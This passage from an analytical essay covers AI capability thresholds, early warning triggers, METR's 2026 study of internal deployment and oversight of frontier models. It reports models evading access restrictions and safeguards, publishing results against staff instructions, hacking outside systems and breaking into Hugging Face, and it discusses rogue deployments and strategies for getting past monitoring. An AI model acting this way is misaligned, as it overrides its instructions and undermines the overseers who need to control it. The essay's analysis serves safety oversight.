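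The average lag for weaker testing falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 when the harder tests are removed, because the average includes only the crossings that testers detect. A developer that judged its tests by how quickly they had caught past crossings could think the tests had improved when they had become four times as likely to miss a crossing.

Long planning tasks are similarly scarce, so a developer has many more tasks for detecting a 5-hour horizon than a 40-hour one. This is another argument for an early trigger. But a developer who tests only at the low end won't know how far past the trigger its models have gone. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between tests near the current frontier and harder ones.

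The paper's numbers are illustrative too, and its model leaves out false alarms. The model also puts all danger on one scale, but an AI's ability to plan and its ability to hide a plan may improve at different rates. Better tests can't fix one obstacle the paper lists, which is that people working to a deadline may dismiss a correct warning as a false alarm, then design new tests to justify dismissing it.

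### Does the warning ability come first?

An early trigger works only if some warning ability appears well before the dangerous one. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) call this warning ability a "precursor capability". For it to give warning, they say, a model must need the precursor to develop the dangerous ability, testers must be able to elicit the precursor, and the gap between the two abilities must be large enough for scheduled tests to catch the first before the second appears. They accept that some abilities come in a predictable order, such as basic programming before writing complicated code with a hidden back door. But they argue that nobody can yet rigorously justify relying on such an order, or on the size of the gap.

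In their other 2024 paper, on the limits of evaluations, Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways the plan can fail. The gap between the warning ability and the dangerous one may be smaller than expected, so that the dangerous ability appears before the next scheduled test. Or both abilities may appear together because they have a common cause. For example, a developer might treat the ability to complete day-long software projects as a warning of the ability to complete month-long secret ones. If models fail at both mainly because they don't notice when a plan has stopped working, improving that skill could produce both abilities in the same model. A better elicitation method could also raise both at once.

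This criticism seems weaker when the two abilities differ only in task length. A model that can finish 40-hour software projects can usually finish 5-hour ones, and METR's measured horizons have passed through the lengths in between. The criticism is much stronger when the warning is based on ordinary work but the danger comes from covert work, because a sevenfold margin in ordinary task length wouldn't guarantee any margin in covert ability.

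Barnett and Thiergart also point out that forecasts need a track record, and that there may not be many generations of models before one is dangerous. They propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review them, and stop development if the justification is inadequate. Applying this rule strictly could halt frontier development immediately, because they argue that several of the assumptions can't currently be justified. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even without a halt. If a developer stated its elicitation gap, its testing interval and how fast its models were improving, anyone could check whether its margin was wide enough.

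### Work that comes before release

A developer's staff often use a model before the public can. If the developer verifies the model's goals only in time for release, the model may already have edited training code, analysed safety tests or helped build its successor.

Timing matters more for misalignment than for misuse. If testers find before release that a model could help someone build a weapon, they have found it in time, as long as nobody has stolen the model. But a misaligned model could do harm before release, as soon as the developer starts using it. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that gets past a company's security and copies itself to a server nobody is monitoring.

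The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) shows that external testing has sometimes come late. Asked whether their external safety tests took place before or after broad internal deployment, one company answered "after". Another said it had completed only the tests on situational awareness, scheming and cyber-offence beforehand. That order makes sense if the company couldn't finish every test in time, because those three subjects matter most when a model works inside the company.

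The law gives developers only a limited reason to test sooner. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) says that AI transparency laws in places such as California, New York and the European Union cover models only once companies start selling them to the public. This seems slightly too strong, because the framework OpenAI wrote for the Californian and European rules also covers internal models for the risk that they circumvent oversight, though only "in some cases".

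Some models never reach a release-based test. The main model in the July break-in at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, as 日本時事新聞 reports, so a test scheduled for its release would never have happened. In August, Meta disclosed that a model still in development had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its set-up, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). In both cases the model did harm during a test, so developers need some protection in place before they have test results.

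### What METR found inside four companies

METR's report of May 2026 is the best outside evidence about AI companies' internal use of their models. It covered the four weeks to 16 March and found that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not highly robust ones. METR had access to each company's strongest internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them.

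A robust rogue deployment differs from a small one largely in how much long-horizon planning it requires. An agent mainly needs its user's permissions and a gap in the monitoring to start one, but to keep it going, the agent would have to avoid any serious mistake for weeks and survive an investigation. According to 80,000 Hours, the agents were far from able to do this. When a METR researcher gave Anthropic's best internal models 32 strategies for getting past the company's monitoring, half of them effective and half not, the models did little better than chance at identifying the effective ones. The researcher expected Anthropic to catch a misbehaving Claude within days, or weeks at most.

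By then, the companies had declared few relevant thresholds crossed. Anthropic had placed Claude Opus 4.6 below AI R&D-4, its threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, and Google had placed Gemini 3 Pro below the critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI did not rate a model Critical for cybersecurity until September, when it gave Astra that rating, and it did not publish its tiers for loss of control until May.

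This doesn't prove that the thresholds were too high. Replacing a junior researcher is a different ability from starting a small rogue deployment, and METR's finding that the agents couldn't make one robust suggests they were still short of the most dangerous level. If the ability to start a small deployment counts as the warning and the ability to make it robust counts as the danger, the warning came first. But METR found the first ability through a voluntary pilot project, and none of the thresholds above was designed to detect it. The warning period may also have been short, because METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

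The pilot wasn't designed to hold companies to account. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and they could redact private information about themselves. METR challenged a redaction only if it met a relatively high bar. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusion. It stands by its findings, but a regulator couldn't rely on this arrangement to detect a threshold that a company had missed.

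### OpenAI's long-horizon model

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave some staff limited access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model misbehaved during use in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had missed.

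In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but the task instructions said to publish them on a public code site. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then published the results. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, the model evaded a safeguard while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and told the user that it was doing so.

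OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added monitoring that covers a whole session instead of one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed low in severity. It then restored limited access.

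These incidents support the argument that some kinds of misbehaviour appear only once a model can work for a long time. They also show that better capability testing wouldn't always have prevented the delay. OpenAI already knew the model could work for long periods, but it lacked tests of how the model would behave over such periods, and wrote suitable ones only after staff had used it. The example above allows two months for goal verification on the assumption that the right tests already exist. If the developer has to invent them first, verification could take much longer.

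A pause also can't undo everything. OpenAI quickly withdrew the published results, but other participants in a public contest had already seen and used the method. Six later records credited it, including one set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This did no harm because the method was only a faster way to train a small language model, but the outcome would have been different if the model had published its own weights.

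### The record of warnings and responses

People who think the present system works can point out that no catastrophe followed any of these events and that the companies acted on the warnings they got.

Astra is the best example of a threshold working as intended. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company had concluded the night before, from a few days of tests and from expert assessments, that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI immediately required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, as it later explained. It confirmed the rating 25 days later, so acting on "cannot rule out" started the response almost a month earlier than waiting for confirmation would have. OpenAI's written policy had committed it to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two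 weeks* (2026), and the company did pause part of its AI development, which it had never done before over safety.

OpenAI also responded fairly quickly on 20 September, when an agent in training gained limited internet access. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system flagged the access within 15 minutes and a person began checking 3 minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run after about two and a half hours, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

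| 2026 | Response | What prompted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By July | OpenAI pauses staff access to its long-horizon model | Incidents during use |
| July | OpenAI pauses much of its research use of frontier models | The Hugging Face break-in |
| August | OpenAI adds safeguards for Astra | A capability threshold it could not rule out |
| September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | An alert from its monitoring |
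| November | Anthropic delays its next frontier model | A wish for higher safety standards, with no specific incident |

A capability threshold prompted only one of these five responses, and it was a threshold for hacking. Three of the others followed something a model had already done. Responding to incidents is a reasonable way to catch models that misbehave openly, but it gets less reliable as models get better at hiding what they do, and the number of detected incidents could then fall while the danger grew.

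The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the triggers were on time. If each late trigger carried a 2% chance of catastrophe, a company could have ten late triggers and still avoid catastrophe 82% of the time. The incidents so far are more reassuring, because the harm has been limited and people have noticed it, as the warning-ability assumption predicts. This is some evidence against the fear that dangerous abilities will arrive without warning, at least for the models of 2026.

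### Checks before internal use

The most direct remedy is to examine a model before staff rely on it, as OpenAI's November procedure requires. The main gap is the earlier research stage, because the company can already do a lot with a model then. 日本時事新聞 cites OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, as an example of research on a larger scale than ordinary public use. The September incident also showed that isolation can fail at this stage.

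OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which would help most once someone has decided to give that order. In September, more than two hours passed between the start of the human check and the end of the run, so deciding to stop it may have taken longer than stopping it.

In an essay on 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, calls such measures "speed limits". If horizons double every 4 months, they grow by only about 8% in 14 days, so the wait adds little to the safety margin. It also covers only a quarter of a two-month examination. Its main benefit is that Anthropic can run some tests before a model helps to build its successor. The wait would be more useful if it ended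 when the tests were complete instead of on a fixed day. It also doesn't apply to safety research, where a misaligned model could distort the evidence about itself.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. At the same doubling time, horizons would grow by about 27% in six weeks. The delay could have a longer-lasting effect if the company uses it to get faster at verifying goals. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to safety projects. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. He still sees a role for thresholds, since ABC News reports that he wants the law to block the training or deployment of models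 that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Developers can save more time by verifying goals while a model is still in training. OpenAI said in August that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. If verification finished at the same time as the capability test, the overshoot in the first example would fall from 7.1 times the threshold to about 5. The developer would have to repeat some of the verification on the finished model, because training can change its behaviour until it ends.

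### How to tell that a trigger was late

To find out whether a trigger was late, a developer would need to keep old models and retest them. Suppose staff start using a model on training code on 10 March. On 20 March, testers measure its horizon at 5 hours, below the 8-hour threshold, so nobody examines its goals. In late August, testers give the saved model better tools and a larger computing budget and measure a horizon of 15 hours, and goal verification starts on 1 September. If the testers could have got the same result in March, verification started more than five months late, and the model worked on training code throughout.

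The retest should be run twice, once with only the tools and methods that existed in March, to show what the first testers missed, and once with the best available in August, to show how much the model gained from later inventions. If only the second run shows a large gain, that would mean the March test was sound but the margin was too narrow for a model that stayed in use.

The developer would also need dated records of when staff first used the model, what it had access to, when each test took place, and when goal verification began and ended. It would need to record incidents too, particularly those where a model did something it had seemed unable to do in tests. The Hugging Face break-in is the closest known case, but nobody has published a retest showing how far OpenAI had underestimated the model.

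Retests over several generations would show whether a developer's margin for elicitation was wide enough. A margin that allows for tests understating horizons by a factor of 3 would look sound if retests raised the measured horizons by factors of 1.5, 2 and 1.8, but factors of 2, 4 and 7 would show that it had become too small. The retests have to include models that stayed below the threshold, because the original tests may have missed some that should have crossed it.
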